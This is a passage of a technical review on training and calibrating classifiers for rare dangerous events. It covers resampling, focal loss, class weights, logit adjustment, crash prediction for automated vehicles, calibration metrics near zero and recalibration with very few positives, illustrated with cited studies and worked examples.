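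The labels came from an oracle, in these experiments a program, that either corrected the agent as it acted or demonstrated the task. A single "unacceptable" label proves that a state is a blind spot. However many "acceptable" labels a state has, it may still be one, because a rarer, dangerous situation can look the same to the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to estimate each state's true label, and the share of states that are blind spots, from these noisy labels.

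They held back 30 percent of the data, repeated the blind spots in the rest until the classes were balanced, and trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees). They then chose the threshold at which the share of held-back states flagged as blind spots matched the share of blind spots in the training data. They had to estimate that share from the labels, so label errors carry over to the threshold.

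The matching rule makes the number of flagged cases equal the number of dangerous ones. Flagged cases are the true positives plus the false alarms, and dangerous cases are the true positives plus the misses, so there are as many misses as false alarms. Precision then equals recall, and the rule in effect treats both errors as equally bad. Applied to the "excellent" classifier of the previous section at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would give about 78 false alarms per million actions and miss about 78 of the 100 dangerous ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers weight precision and recall equally, and suggest a different threshold where making a mistake is worse than asking a question.

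How the data was collected mattered more than the rule. In Catcher, a game of catching fruit in which some fruits are secretly harmful, the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on unseen states was 0.99 when the oracle labelled random states and accepted only the best action. The score was 0.46 when the oracle corrected the agent during play, because the labels covered only states the agent visited. It was 0.15 when a lenient oracle, which accepted most actions, gave demonstrations and then reviewed the agent's choices. The oracle had avoided harmful fruit, so the data had almost no examples of getting too close to it.

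In a version of the game FlappyBird with the lenient oracle, an agent that never asked for help averaged −316 points and one that always asked averaged 12.7. An agent trained on corrections asked 14 percent of the time and averaged −125. An agent trained on reviewed demonstrations asked 5 percent of the time and averaged −373, worse than never asking. Resampling could not help here, because repeating the few known blind spots adds no examples of the unknown ones. A follow-up paper, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), extended each correction to the states the agent would probably have reached next, which gave the classifier examples of dangerous states that the agent had not visited.

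### Clinical evidence on resampling

Medical researchers have tested resampling more carefully than anyone in reinforcement learning, because doctors act on predicted risks and diseases are often rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) compared logistic regression models trained on the original data with models trained after one of three corrections: random undersampling, which drops negatives; random oversampling, which repeats positives; and SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. The study used ovarian cancer diagnosis data and 24 simulated settings that varied in the number of training cases (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (between 3 and 24), and the share of cases with the outcome (30, 10 or 1 percent).

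All three corrections led to strongly overestimated risks, and none raised the area under the ROC curve. The corrected models had higher recall at the usual threshold of 0.5, but lowering the uncorrected model's threshold had a similar effect. The odds correction explains why. If 1 percent of patients have the disease, balanced training turns a true risk of 1 percent into a score of 0.5. Flagging scores above 0.5 in the balanced model therefore amounts to flagging risks above 1 percent in the original one. A doctor who read the balanced model's score as a probability would tell a patient with an average risk that the chance of disease was 50 percent.

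Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the comparison with several machine-learning algorithms, including ones more flexible than logistic regression. They used simulations that varied the sample size, number of predictors and outcome frequency, and a case study of intensive-care records. In every simulated setting, the uncorrected models were calibrated as well as the corrected ones or better. The corrected models again overestimated risk, and recalibrating them on further data did not always fix this.

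That last finding limits how much we can trust the odds correction. The formula is exact only if resampling leaves the distribution of cases within each class unchanged. Undersampling discards information about safe cases, and SMOTE adds positives that may not resemble any real patient. A flexible model can also memorize the few positives it sees repeatedly, which makes its scores for new cases wrong in ways that correcting the base rate does not fix.

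### Where resampling did help

Resampling has improved ranking in other settings. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2018), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, created artificial imbalance in three standard image collections and compared several remedies by the area under the ROC curve. Oversampling until the classes were balanced was the best method in almost all of their tests, and it did not make the networks overfit. When overall accuracy matters, they also advised adjusting the outputs for the original class proportions, which is the same odds correction. On tabular data, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, found that balancing helped weaker classifiers, such as single decision trees, but not strong ones.

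Balanced training probably helps neural networks because they learn from small batches. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 32 examples drawn at random contains a dangerous one only about once in 31 batches, and the batches in between only train the network to answer "safe". A half-and-half batch contains 16 dangerous examples. Reweighting the loss gives the same balance on average, but dangerous examples still appear rarely, and each one causes a large correction.

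A Cart-Pole fear model takes only four input numbers, so the clinical results are more relevant to it, and they suggest that balanced batches would not improve its ranking. A fear model that works from game images is closer to the networks of Buda and colleagues. Both kinds still need the danger buffer to keep them from forgetting, so it is better to correct their scores after training. The program already counts catastrophes and moves, which gives it the base rate, and it can apply the odds correction to each score before multiplying by λ. The corrected scores would still need to be checked against held-out data, given what Carriero and colleagues found.

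## Focal loss in object detection: weighting rare and hard examples

Resampling changes how often each kind of example appears in training. A developer can instead leave the data alone and change how much each example counts in the loss. The best-known method of this kind, focal loss, comes from object detection in photographs, where positives can be as rare as catastrophes are for an agent.

### A hundred thousand boxes per photograph

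Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, studied detectors that lay about 100,000 boxes over an image and score each one for whether it contains an object. The few boxes that contain an object are the positives, and the background boxes are the negatives. Slower, two-stage detectors avoid most of this imbalance by first discarding all but one or two thousand boxes, then training on batches with, for example, three background boxes for every box that contains an object.

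Most background boxes are easy to recognise, so each adds little to the loss, but Lin and colleagues found that together they overwhelm the few boxes that matter. Their first attempt to train with ordinary cross-entropy failed quickly. A new network gives every box a score of about 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss for each background box, or about 69,000 per image. They then set the network's final layer so that every box started at 0.01, which cut this total to about 1,000, and the network trained successfully. A developer can also start a catastrophe classifier at a low score.

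### Weighted cross-entropy

The simplest change to the loss is to multiply it by a constant w on the positives:

- dangerous example: loss = −w × ln(s)
- safe example: loss = −ln(1 − s)

Here s is the danger score. Suppose that among cases that look alike, a share p is dangerous. The average loss on them is −w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). Its slope is zero where w × p / s = (1 − p) / (1 − s), which rearranges to

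s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p)

A weight of w therefore multiplies the learned odds of danger by w. With 1 dangerous example in 1,000 and a weight of 999, a true risk of 0.1 percent becomes a score of 0.5, as with half-and-half batches. Dividing the learned odds by w, a form of the odds correction, recovers the true probability.

A weight on the positive class multiplies the loss of every dangerous example by the same factor, whether the model already scores it at 0.99 or only at 0.01.

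### The focal loss formula

Focal loss also depends on how well the model is doing on each example. Let q be the score that the model gives to the true label, which is s for a dangerous example and 1 − s for a safe one. Then

focal loss = −α × (1 − q)^γ × ln(q)

The focusing parameter γ controls how strongly the loss shrinks on examples the model gets right. At γ = 0, the loss is weighted cross-entropy. At γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 counts 100 times less than under cross-entropy, and one with q = 0.968 about 1,000 times less. An example with q below 0.5 counts at most 4 times less. The class weight is α for positives and 1 − α for negatives, so it acts like a w of α / (1 − α).

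With γ = 2 and no class weight, 10,000 easy safe examples and one missed danger compare as follows.

| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 safe examples scored 0.01, total | 100 | 0.01 |
| One dangerous example scored 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Dangerous example's share of the loss | 2% | 99% |

Training follows the slope of the loss, and the slopes shift in the same way. The slopes here are taken with respect to the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which the network computes before converting it to a score. Under cross-entropy, the safe examples push scores down with slopes that total 100 in size, and the dangerous one pushes up with a slope of 0.9. Under focal loss, these figures are 0.03 and 1.1.

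Focal loss also concentrates training on safe examples that look dangerous. A safe example scored 0.9 has a loss of 1.9, the same as a dangerous one scored 0.1. When Lin and colleagues applied a trained detector to about 10 million background boxes, a small fraction of them, the hard ones, accounted for the vast majority of the background loss. For a catastrophe classifier, this should help reduce false alarms, but it makes wrong labels more harmful, because a mislabelled example always looks hard. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite of robust losses, which give outliers less weight. Labelling by fear radius, as the intrinsic fear agent does, produces many wrong labels, since some of the states before a catastrophe were harmless.

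### What the ablations found

Lin and colleagues compared losses on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured average precision (AP), which is the area under the precision-recall curve on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over kinds of object and over several standards for how closely a box must fit. The same network gave these results:

| Loss | γ | α | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
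| Cross-entropy, equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0 | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0 | 0.99 | 28.7 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0 | 0.999 | 25.1 |
| Focal loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 32.9 |
| Focal loss | 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| Focal loss | 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

Class weights alone gained at most 0.9 points over plain cross-entropy. An α of 0.999, which would balance the classes if there were 999 background boxes per object, lost 5 points. The best focal loss gained 3.8 points with an α of 0.25, which weights an object box a third as much as a background box. Lin and colleagues explain that object boxes need less emphasis once focal loss has reduced the weight of easy background boxes.

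"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" also tested hard example mining, which trains only on the boxes with the highest loss. On a larger network, the detector trained this way reached an average precision of 32.8, compared with 36.0 with focal loss. The paper's best detector reached 40.8, higher than all earlier one-stage and two-stage detectors.

Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about catastrophes. Lin and colleagues trained on about 115,000 images, so objects were rare as a share of boxes but numerous in total. Focal loss solved the imbalance, but it cannot make up for the lack of variety when a developer has only 50 dangerous examples. The experiment's metric, average precision, measures only how well the detector ranks boxes, so it would not change if every score were ten times too high.

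### Why focal scores are not probabilities

The score that minimises average cross-entropy is the true probability, but this does not hold for focal loss. Suppose a group of cases has a true risk of 0.1 percent, so that 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. With γ = 2 and no class weight, a score of 0.001 gives an average focal loss of 0.0069, almost all of it from the one dangerous case. A score of 0.073 gives the minimum, 0.0027. Raising the score greatly reduces the loss on the dangerous case and adds little on the 999 safe ones, because focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model gets mostly right.

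The same calculation at other risks gives these scores:

| True probability of danger | Score that minimises focal loss | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.034 | 335 times |
| 0.1% | 0.073 | 73 times |
| 1% | 0.154 | 15 times |
| 10% | 0.306 | 3 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | none |

For a small risk p, the score is roughly the cube root of p/3, so it rises much less than in proportion to the risk. As with half-and-half training, a penalty based on this score steers the agent wrongly, because one state with a 1 percent risk gets a smaller penalty (0.154) than five states with a 0.01 percent risk each (0.168 in total).

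A gate can use the focal score directly if its threshold is converted, as it is after resampling. To block actions with a risk above 0.1 percent, the threshold on the focal score should be 0.073. A threshold of 0.001 would block every action with a risk above about 3 in a billion.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss gives true probabilities in general only when γ = 0. They also prove that it still identifies the more likely class, and they derive a formula that recovers the probability. For two classes it is

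p = h(s) / (h(s) + h(1 − s)), where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ × (1 − v)^(γ − 1) × v × ln(v)]

The formula has no parameters to fit, so it needs no extra data. If the developer also used a class weight, they must then divide the odds of the recovered p by α / (1 − α). With the settings Lin and colleagues preferred, γ = 2 and α = 0.25, a true risk of 0.1 percent leads to a score of about 0.05.

### How the same loss can improve calibration

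Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that focal loss often improves calibration. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network had a calibration error of 17.5 percent with cross-entropy and 5.1 percent with focal loss at γ = 3. After temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, the error was 3.4 percent with cross-entropy and 2.0 percent with focal loss.

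"Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss" traces poor calibration to networks that keep training after they classify nearly every training example correctly. Cross-entropy still falls if the logits grow, so the network becomes more confident on all examples, including test examples it gets wrong. Focal loss slows this growth by shrinking the updates from examples the network already gets right.

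Charoenphakdee and colleagues reconcile the two results. Their proof applies to a model that minimises the average loss, which requires enough data and successful training. A large network trained on limited data tends to be overconfident, while focal loss pulls scores toward 0.5, and at some value of γ the two errors roughly cancel. In their tests on the 10-class CIFAR-10 dataset, the best γ was 0 for a small network, 1 for a larger one and 2 for the largest. It rose to 3 when they trained the largest network on a tenth of the data. On most of 30 further datasets, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss.

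Another reason is that photographs have nearly certain labels. Mukhoti and colleagues say that focal loss does not give true probabilities in general, but does if each input has only one possible label. Traffic situations don't meet that condition, because the same situation can end in a crash one time in a thousand. On their only two-class task, judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive, focal loss at γ = 3 had a calibration error of 16.1 percent, compared with 7.4 for cross-entropy. The best temperature was 0.5, which means that the scores were too close to the middle. A catastrophe classifier that is too unsure that a case is safe overstates its danger.

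*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that researchers have reported better calibration both with ordinary focal loss and with inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to confident predictions. A developer therefore can't assume that either loss will improve a particular classifier's calibration, and has to check its scores on held-out cases.

### When class weights lose their effect

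The rule that a weight of w multiplies the learned odds by w assumes that the model must compromise between dangerous and safe examples. A large neural network can often fit every training label, so it has nothing to compromise on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what happens then. (Lipton also led the work on the fear model.)

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, using 17 sets of weights that ranged from 256 times as much weight on cats to 256 times as much on dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights. On average, 82 percent of the 17 models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weights but different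 random starting points agreed only 78 percent of the time, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

The form of the cross-entropy loss explains this. Once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, its loss is about e^(−m), where m is the logit in favour of the true label. Multiplying that loss by 256 is equivalent to lowering m by ln(256), or about 5.5. If the network can fit all the labels, training keeps increasing the logits, so this fixed difference matters less and less. Earlier theory on linear networks shows that the decision boundary ends up where the gap between the two classes is widest, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

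Byrd and Lipton found several exceptions:

- Stopping early preserved the effect. A language model that developers usually fine-tune for 3 or 4 passes needed over 100 before the most extreme weights stopped mattering.
- L2 regularisation, which penalizes large network parameters, restored some of the effect, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
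- Removing examples from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo the change.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats these experiments and reports consistent results. According to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), weights affect how fast a linear model converges when a straight boundary can separate the classes.

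A developer who weights dangerous examples by 999 might later correct the scores by dividing their odds by 999. If the network has fitted all its labels and the effect of the weight has faded, this correction makes the odds of danger up to 999 times too low, and a gate that uses the scores would let through actions it should block. The developer has to measure how much the weight inflates the scores on held-out data instead of calculating it from w.

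### Logit adjustment and margin losses

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, include the base rate in the loss. *BeeTLe* (2023), a paper on predicting which parts of a protein antibodies recognise, gives a two-class form. During training, this form adds the logarithm of the base-rate odds to the network's logit before computing the cross-entropy. With 1 dangerous example in 1,000, the offset is ln(1/999), or −6.9, so the network must produce a logit of 6.9 instead of 0 to give a dangerous example a probability of 0.5.

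After training, the program drops the offset and flags every case with a logit above 0. Ideally, these are the cases whose true risk is above the base rate. Adding the offset back gives an ordinary probability, so one network can both flag cases and estimate their probability. Menon and colleagues also describe a version that trains with plain cross-entropy and subtracts the offset afterwards. The two versions should give the same solution in simple models but may not in neural networks.

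Menon and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their loss minimises the balanced error, the average of the false-negative and false-positive rates. Minimising this error is the same as maximising Peirce's score, so a developer who weighs misses and false alarms differently from that score needs a different threshold.

Margin losses instead require the network to be right by a wider gap on rare classes. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) starts from a bound on each class's test error. The bound shrinks as the class's number of examples n grows and as its margin grows, where the margin is the smallest gap by which the model gets the class's training examples right. Moving the decision boundary away from one class brings it closer to the other, and the best compromise for two classes gives each a margin proportional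 to 1 / n^(1/4). With 100 dangerous examples and a million safe ones, the dangerous class gets a margin 10 times as wide. The loss enforces these margins by subtracting the true class's margin from its logit before computing cross-entropy.

Cao and colleagues also found that weighting or resampling from the start produced worse internal features than ordinary training. They therefore weighted the rare classes only after the learning rate dropped, which worked better than weighting them throughout.

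Menon and colleagues object that this margin depends only on the frequency of the true class, so the loss does not minimise the balanced error even with two classes and unlimited data. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) also supports logit adjustment. It proves that, in a simplified model where every class is equally easy to recognise, the worst class's error is no higher with logit adjustment than with margin adjustment.

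Like a loss weight, a fixed offset can matter less as the logits grow, because shifting a logit by 6.9 has nearly the same effect on a confidently classified example as multiplying its loss by 999. Cao and colleagues limit that growth by fixing the length of the vectors that produce the logits. Menon and colleagues multiply the offset by a tunable factor because real networks are often badly calibrated. However, *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) proves that the guarantee for the balanced error holds only if this factor is 1.

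Combining corrections for class imbalance can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests balanced resampling and logit adjustment, separately and together, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. Accuracy on the rare classes was 18.2 percent with balanced resampling, 26.1 percent with logit adjustment and 31.4 percent with both. But adding resampling to logit adjustment lowered accuracy on the common classes from 62.4 to 48.7 percent. In a catastrophe classifier, where the common class is the safe cases, that loss would appear as false alarms.

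Like the odds correction, all of these methods assume that the rare examples in training resemble those the model will be used on later. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption often fails for logit adjustment when a class has few examples.

### Recent use in danger classifiers

Focal loss is still a common choice for detecting dangerous events. *ViTs for Action Classification in Videos* (2026) describes a classifier trained with γ = 1.6 to detect risky tackles in videos of American football practice. The researchers chose this moderate value to focus training on hard cases without completely ignoring easy ones. At that setting, an example with q = 0.9 keeps about 2.5 percent of its cross-entropy loss.

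*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) criticizes focal loss for medical use because it penalizes a cancer mistaken for a benign growth as much as a benign growth mistaken for cancer. This criticism is true of the factor (1 − q)^γ, which depends only on how wrong the model is. The class weight α can make the two errors count differently, but developers usually choose α to improve accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the best α made a positive example count less than a negative one.

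In breast cancer screening, a classifier that dismisses normal scans must similarly avoid dismissing cancers. *TRUST* (2026) includes focal loss and a loss based on the Brier score in its comparisons, to test whether better calibration or better handling of imbalance makes dismissals safer. This test is more relevant to a gate than average precision because it depends on the cancers missed at the chosen threshold.

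Inflated scores do little damage if a classifier only decides which cases to examine next. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used episodes from an agent's own training to train a classifier that predicts whether the agent will fail, given an episode's starting conditions. Their program, Indago, searches for the starting conditions with the highest predicted chance of failure and runs the agent only on those. On a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50 percent more failures overall than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. The search uses the score only to rank candidates, and the simulator then shows whether the agent really fails.

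## Crash prediction for automated vehicles: calibration at tiny base rates

An automated car has to decide whether to brake without first replaying the traffic situation in a simulator. Its software needs a crash probability to weigh against the disadvantages of braking, and in ordinary traffic that probability is tiny. *VZCrash* (2026), which presents a dataset of motion-sensor recordings from vehicles, reports 143 confirmed crashes among 735,000 harsh driving events collected from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours, or about one crash for every 5,100 other events. The review covered only the 1,000 events that the paper's models scored highest, so the count leaves out any crash that all the models scored low.

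### Predicting criticality in three stages

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, try to directly estimate the criticality of a state, which they define as the probability that a safety-critical event, such as a crash or a robot tipping over, will occur within a given time. Automated vehicles are their leading example, but they tested the method on two simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander a small rocket must touch down safely, and in Bipedal Walker a jointed figure must cross stumps and pits. Both had well-trained controllers that seldom failed, and the training data held about 12,600 negatives per positive for the lander and 15,600 for the walker.

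Their method removes easy negatives in stages, so that the remaining data become denser in dangerous cases.

1. A ranking network learns from pairs of one dangerous and one safe state to give the dangerous one the higher number. States below a threshold count as having a criticality of zero, and the program drops them. For the lander, this removed 95 percent of the negatives and kept 99.3 percent of the positives, which cuts the imbalance to about 630 to 1.
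2. A classifier trains on what is left. One branch of the network sees balanced batches and uses focal loss, the other sees random batches and uses cross-entropy, and the classifier mixes their features.
3. Reinforcement learning fine-tunes the last layers. The reward is 1 when a critical event happens and 0 otherwise, so the network's Q-value serves as the estimate of criticality. Only runs that ended in a critical event enter this stage.

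| Task and stage | Dangerous states caught | Safe states cleared | "AUC" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, after stage 2 | 99.13% | 98.41% | 0.961 |
| Lander, after stage 3 | 99.18% | 99.06% | 0.985 |
| Walker, after stage 2 | 90.12% | 88.72% | 0.675 |
| Walker, after stage 3 | 93.09% | 91.66% | 0.716 |

If the test data are as imbalanced as the training data, the final lander model raises about 119 false alarms for each dangerous state it catches, a precision of 0.8 percent, and the walker model raises about 1,400. Bai and colleagues show precision only as curves, which also cover other thresholds.

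They also do not specify which curve their "AUC" refers to. The walker's value is too low to be the ROC area on the same data, because a classifier that catches 93 percent of positives and correctly rejects 92 percent of negatives has a ROC area of at least 0.93 × 0.92, or about 0.86. The figures may be precision-recall areas.

The study does not measure calibration, and there is reason to doubt that the Q-values are calibrated. If the same state occurred in 1,000 runs and one ended in a crash soon afterwards, the true probability is 0.001, but the fine-tuning data contain only the run with the crash, so training pushes the estimate for that state toward 1. Starting from the earlier classifier may hold the estimate down, but that classifier was trained partly with balanced batches and focal loss, which both inflate small probabilities.

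### Later crash predictors

Several later studies also judge predictors mainly by how well they rank cases. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the ROC area, average precision, and precision at recalls of 30, 50 and 70 percent. One of the predictors it compares produces ties because it gives a score of zero whenever no other road user's predicted path overlaps the car's plan. When the required recall falls within a block of tied cases, precision depends on how those cases are ordered, so the study computes the expected precision for a random order.

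For example, suppose 100 of 100,000 situations end in a collision, and a predictor gives a positive score to 30 situations, 20 of which are collisions. Its recall is 20 percent and its precision is 67 percent. Reaching 50 percent recall requires finding 30 more collisions among the other 99,970 situations, which all have the same score, so expected precision drops to about 0.13 percent.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how critical a nearby road user is from its type, size, relative position and relative speed. The researchers trained their model with balanced class weights, which generally inflate the scores unless the scores are corrected.

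The main model in *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025) rates the risk of road locations, and its recall was 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an earlier model. The paper also reports calibration error and the Brier score, but both become hard to interpret when danger is much rarer.

### What the usual measures miss near zero

The standard way to check calibration by eye is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of danger against the score. With ten bins of equal width, as in the example in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), scores of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 fall into the same bin. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, they would be about a tenth of a millimetre apart, although they correspond to 1,000 and 10 predicted crashes per million situations.

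The expected calibration error turns the diagram into one number. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of tree-based classifiers, gives the usual formula:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / n) × |f_m − s_m|

Here n_m of the n cases fall into bin m, f_m is the share of those n_m cases that are dangerous, and s_m is their average score.

A model that always returns 0 puts every case into the first bin, where the average score is 0 and the observed frequency is the base rate b. Its calibration error is therefore b. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between score and outcome, is also b, because the squared gap is 1 for each dangerous case and 0 for each safe one. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, both are 0.0001. A perfect model would get 0 on both, and a model that always returns 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. The logarithmic score, the cross-entropy from the first section, becomes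 infinite with the first crash, because that crash adds −ln(0).

The table compares models that return the same score for every case, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Constant score | Calibration error | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000100 | infinite |
| 0.000001 (100 times too low) | 0.000099 | 0.000100 | 0.00138 |
| 0.0001 (correct) | 0 | 0.000100 | 0.00102 |
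| 0.001 (10 times too high) | 0.0009 | 0.000101 | 0.00169 |
| 0.01 (100 times too high) | 0.0099 | 0.000198 | 0.0105 |

When a constant prediction is 100 times too low, the Brier score barely changes, but the log score rises by about a third and keeps rising as the prediction approaches zero. Software often replaces a prediction of exactly 0 with a very small number to avoid an infinite log score. If that number is 10^−15, the always-zero model gets an average log score of 0.0035, which looks harmless unless compared with the base-rate model's 0.00102. The infinite penalty matters for the filter of Bai and colleagues because the filter assigns zero criticality to the 0.7 percent of dangerous lander states that it drops.

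Solar flare forecasts in *EVEREST* (2026) show how a small calibration error can mislead. The researchers measured the error separately for 71,625 time windows without a flare and 104 windows with one. On the windows without a flare, the error was 0.0097, almost seven times the base rate. They call this excellent, but a model that always returned 0 would have had no error on those windows. On the windows with a flare, the error was 0.42.

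### Reliability plots on a logarithmic scale

A calibration plot with logarithmic axes shows how many times too high or too low the scores are. The developer groups cases into bins that each span, say, a factor of ten, such as scores from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and plots each bin's observed crash frequency against its average score. A bin whose average score is ten times too low then lies the same distance above the diagonal whether that score is 0.00001 or 0.01.

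Take a million invented traffic situations:

| Situations | Average score | Crashes predicted | Crashes observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0.00001 | 9 | 90 | 0.0001 |
| 99,000 | 0.001 | 99 | 99 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 0.005 |

The logarithmic plot shows ten times as many crashes as predicted in the 900,000 quietest situations and a tenth as many as predicted in the 1,000 riskiest. With ten bins of equal width, all three groups could fall into the first bin, which would contain 158 predicted crashes and 194 observed ones. The calibration error would be 0.000036, even though the model is wrong by a factor of ten for nine tenths of its cases.

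Each point needs an error bar based on its number of crashes. Five crashes are compatible with a true average of about 1.6 to 11.7, so the riskiest group's crash frequency lies between 0.16 and 1.2 percent, still well below the predicted 5 percent. A bin with no crashes can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the plot can show an upper limit instead, which is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence for a bin of n cases.

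### Recalibrating with ten positives

If the plot shows that the scores are off, a developer can recalibrate them by learning a function from old scores to probabilities on held-out data. Suppose that data has 100,000 situations and 10 crashes. Ten crashes are compatible with a true average of about 4.8 to 18.4, so even the base rate is uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction.

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't undo the effect of balanced training. Small changes in the constant also have a large effect on low probabilities. Changing it from 1 to 0.9 turns a score of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 28,000.

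Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with two numbers, an intercept and a slope:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1 × s

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that Platt scaling on the raw score s can't calibrate a model that has learned its undersampled training data perfectly. The problem matters most for small scores. With a slope β1 of 10, scores of 0.001 and 0.00001 give probabilities that differ by 1 percent, although the true probabilities differ by a factor of 100. Replacing s with its logit solves this. The correct slope is then 1 and the correct intercept is the logarithm of the share of safe cases that undersampling kept, which is the same as the odds correction.

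Phelps and colleagues also prove that the original form works if the model's errors follow a particular S-shaped curve. When neither case applies, they recommend fitting a flexible smooth curve to the logit. They simulated calibration sets of 100,000 and 1,000,000 cases with average probabilities between 0.2 and 11 percent, so even the set with the fewest positives had about 220. Their recommendation may not hold with 10 positives, because a flexible curve can easily fit random variation in so few cases.

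Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It starts with every case as its own step and merges neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order. With 10 held-out crashes, the function has at most 11 levels, and every situation that scores below the lowest-scoring crash gets a probability of exactly 0. If future crashes resemble the held-out ones, each has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 percent) of scoring lower than all ten, which would give it a probability of zero and an infinite log score.

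Binning replaces each score with the crash rate in its bin. With ten bins of 10,000 situations each, the top bin might contain 7 crashes, the next 2 and the third 1. Every situation in the other seven bins would get a probability of 0. The method could never return a probability above 0.0007, even for a car about to hit a wall.

| Method | Numbers fitted | Result with 10 positives |
|---|---|---|
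| Temperature scaling | 1 | Fairly stable, but can't correct a shifted base rate |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Overall level uncertain by about a factor of 2, slope uncertain as well |
| Isotonic regression | up to 11 levels | Zero for everything below the lowest-scoring crash |
| Binning | 1 per bin | Zero in bins without crashes, rough averages elsewhere |

With so few crashes, the safest approach is probably to apply the odds correction for any known resampling and then fit only an intercept, so that the probabilities on the held-out set add up to 10, the number of crashes in that set. This keeps the model's ranking and leaves no score at exactly zero. It can't correct errors that vary with the score, but 10 crashes are seldom enough to show that pattern anyway.

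### King and Zeng's correction for rare events

Platt scaling here fits a logistic regression to few positives, and such regressions tend to underestimate the probability of rare events. The political scientists King and Zeng studied this problem in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) because wars are rare. Their dataset had one entry per pair of countries for each year since the Second World War, and 1,042 of its 303,814 entries (0.34 percent) were pairs at war.

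They explain the bias with a single predictor that tends to be higher for wars than for peace. Thousands of peaceful pairs are enough to estimate well how high the predictor can go without a war, but a handful of wars is too few to estimate well how low it can go with one. The lowest value in a small sample is nearly always higher than the lowest possible value, so the fitted boundary is too close to the wars and the estimated probability of war is too low.

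For a model with one predictor whose slope is already known, they derive an approximate bias in the intercept:

bias ≈ (b − 0.5) / (n × b × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of positives among n cases. For small b, the bias in the intercept is about −1 divided by twice the number of positives. With 10 crashes, the intercept is too low by 0.05, so small probabilities come out about 5 percent too low. With 1,042 wars, the error is 0.05 percent. In Platt scaling with 10 positives, this bias is much smaller than the uncertainty in the base rate.

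A second error comes from treating the fitted coefficients as exact. King and Zeng average the probability over the uncertainty in the coefficients, which gives approximately

p ≈ p̃ + (0.5 − p̃) × p̃ × (1 − p̃) × V

where p̃ is the probability after correcting the coefficients and V is the variance of the estimated log-odds for that case. For small p̃ the correction raises the probability by a fraction V/2. If the log-odds have a standard error of 1, as they might for an unusual traffic situation, the probability rises by half.

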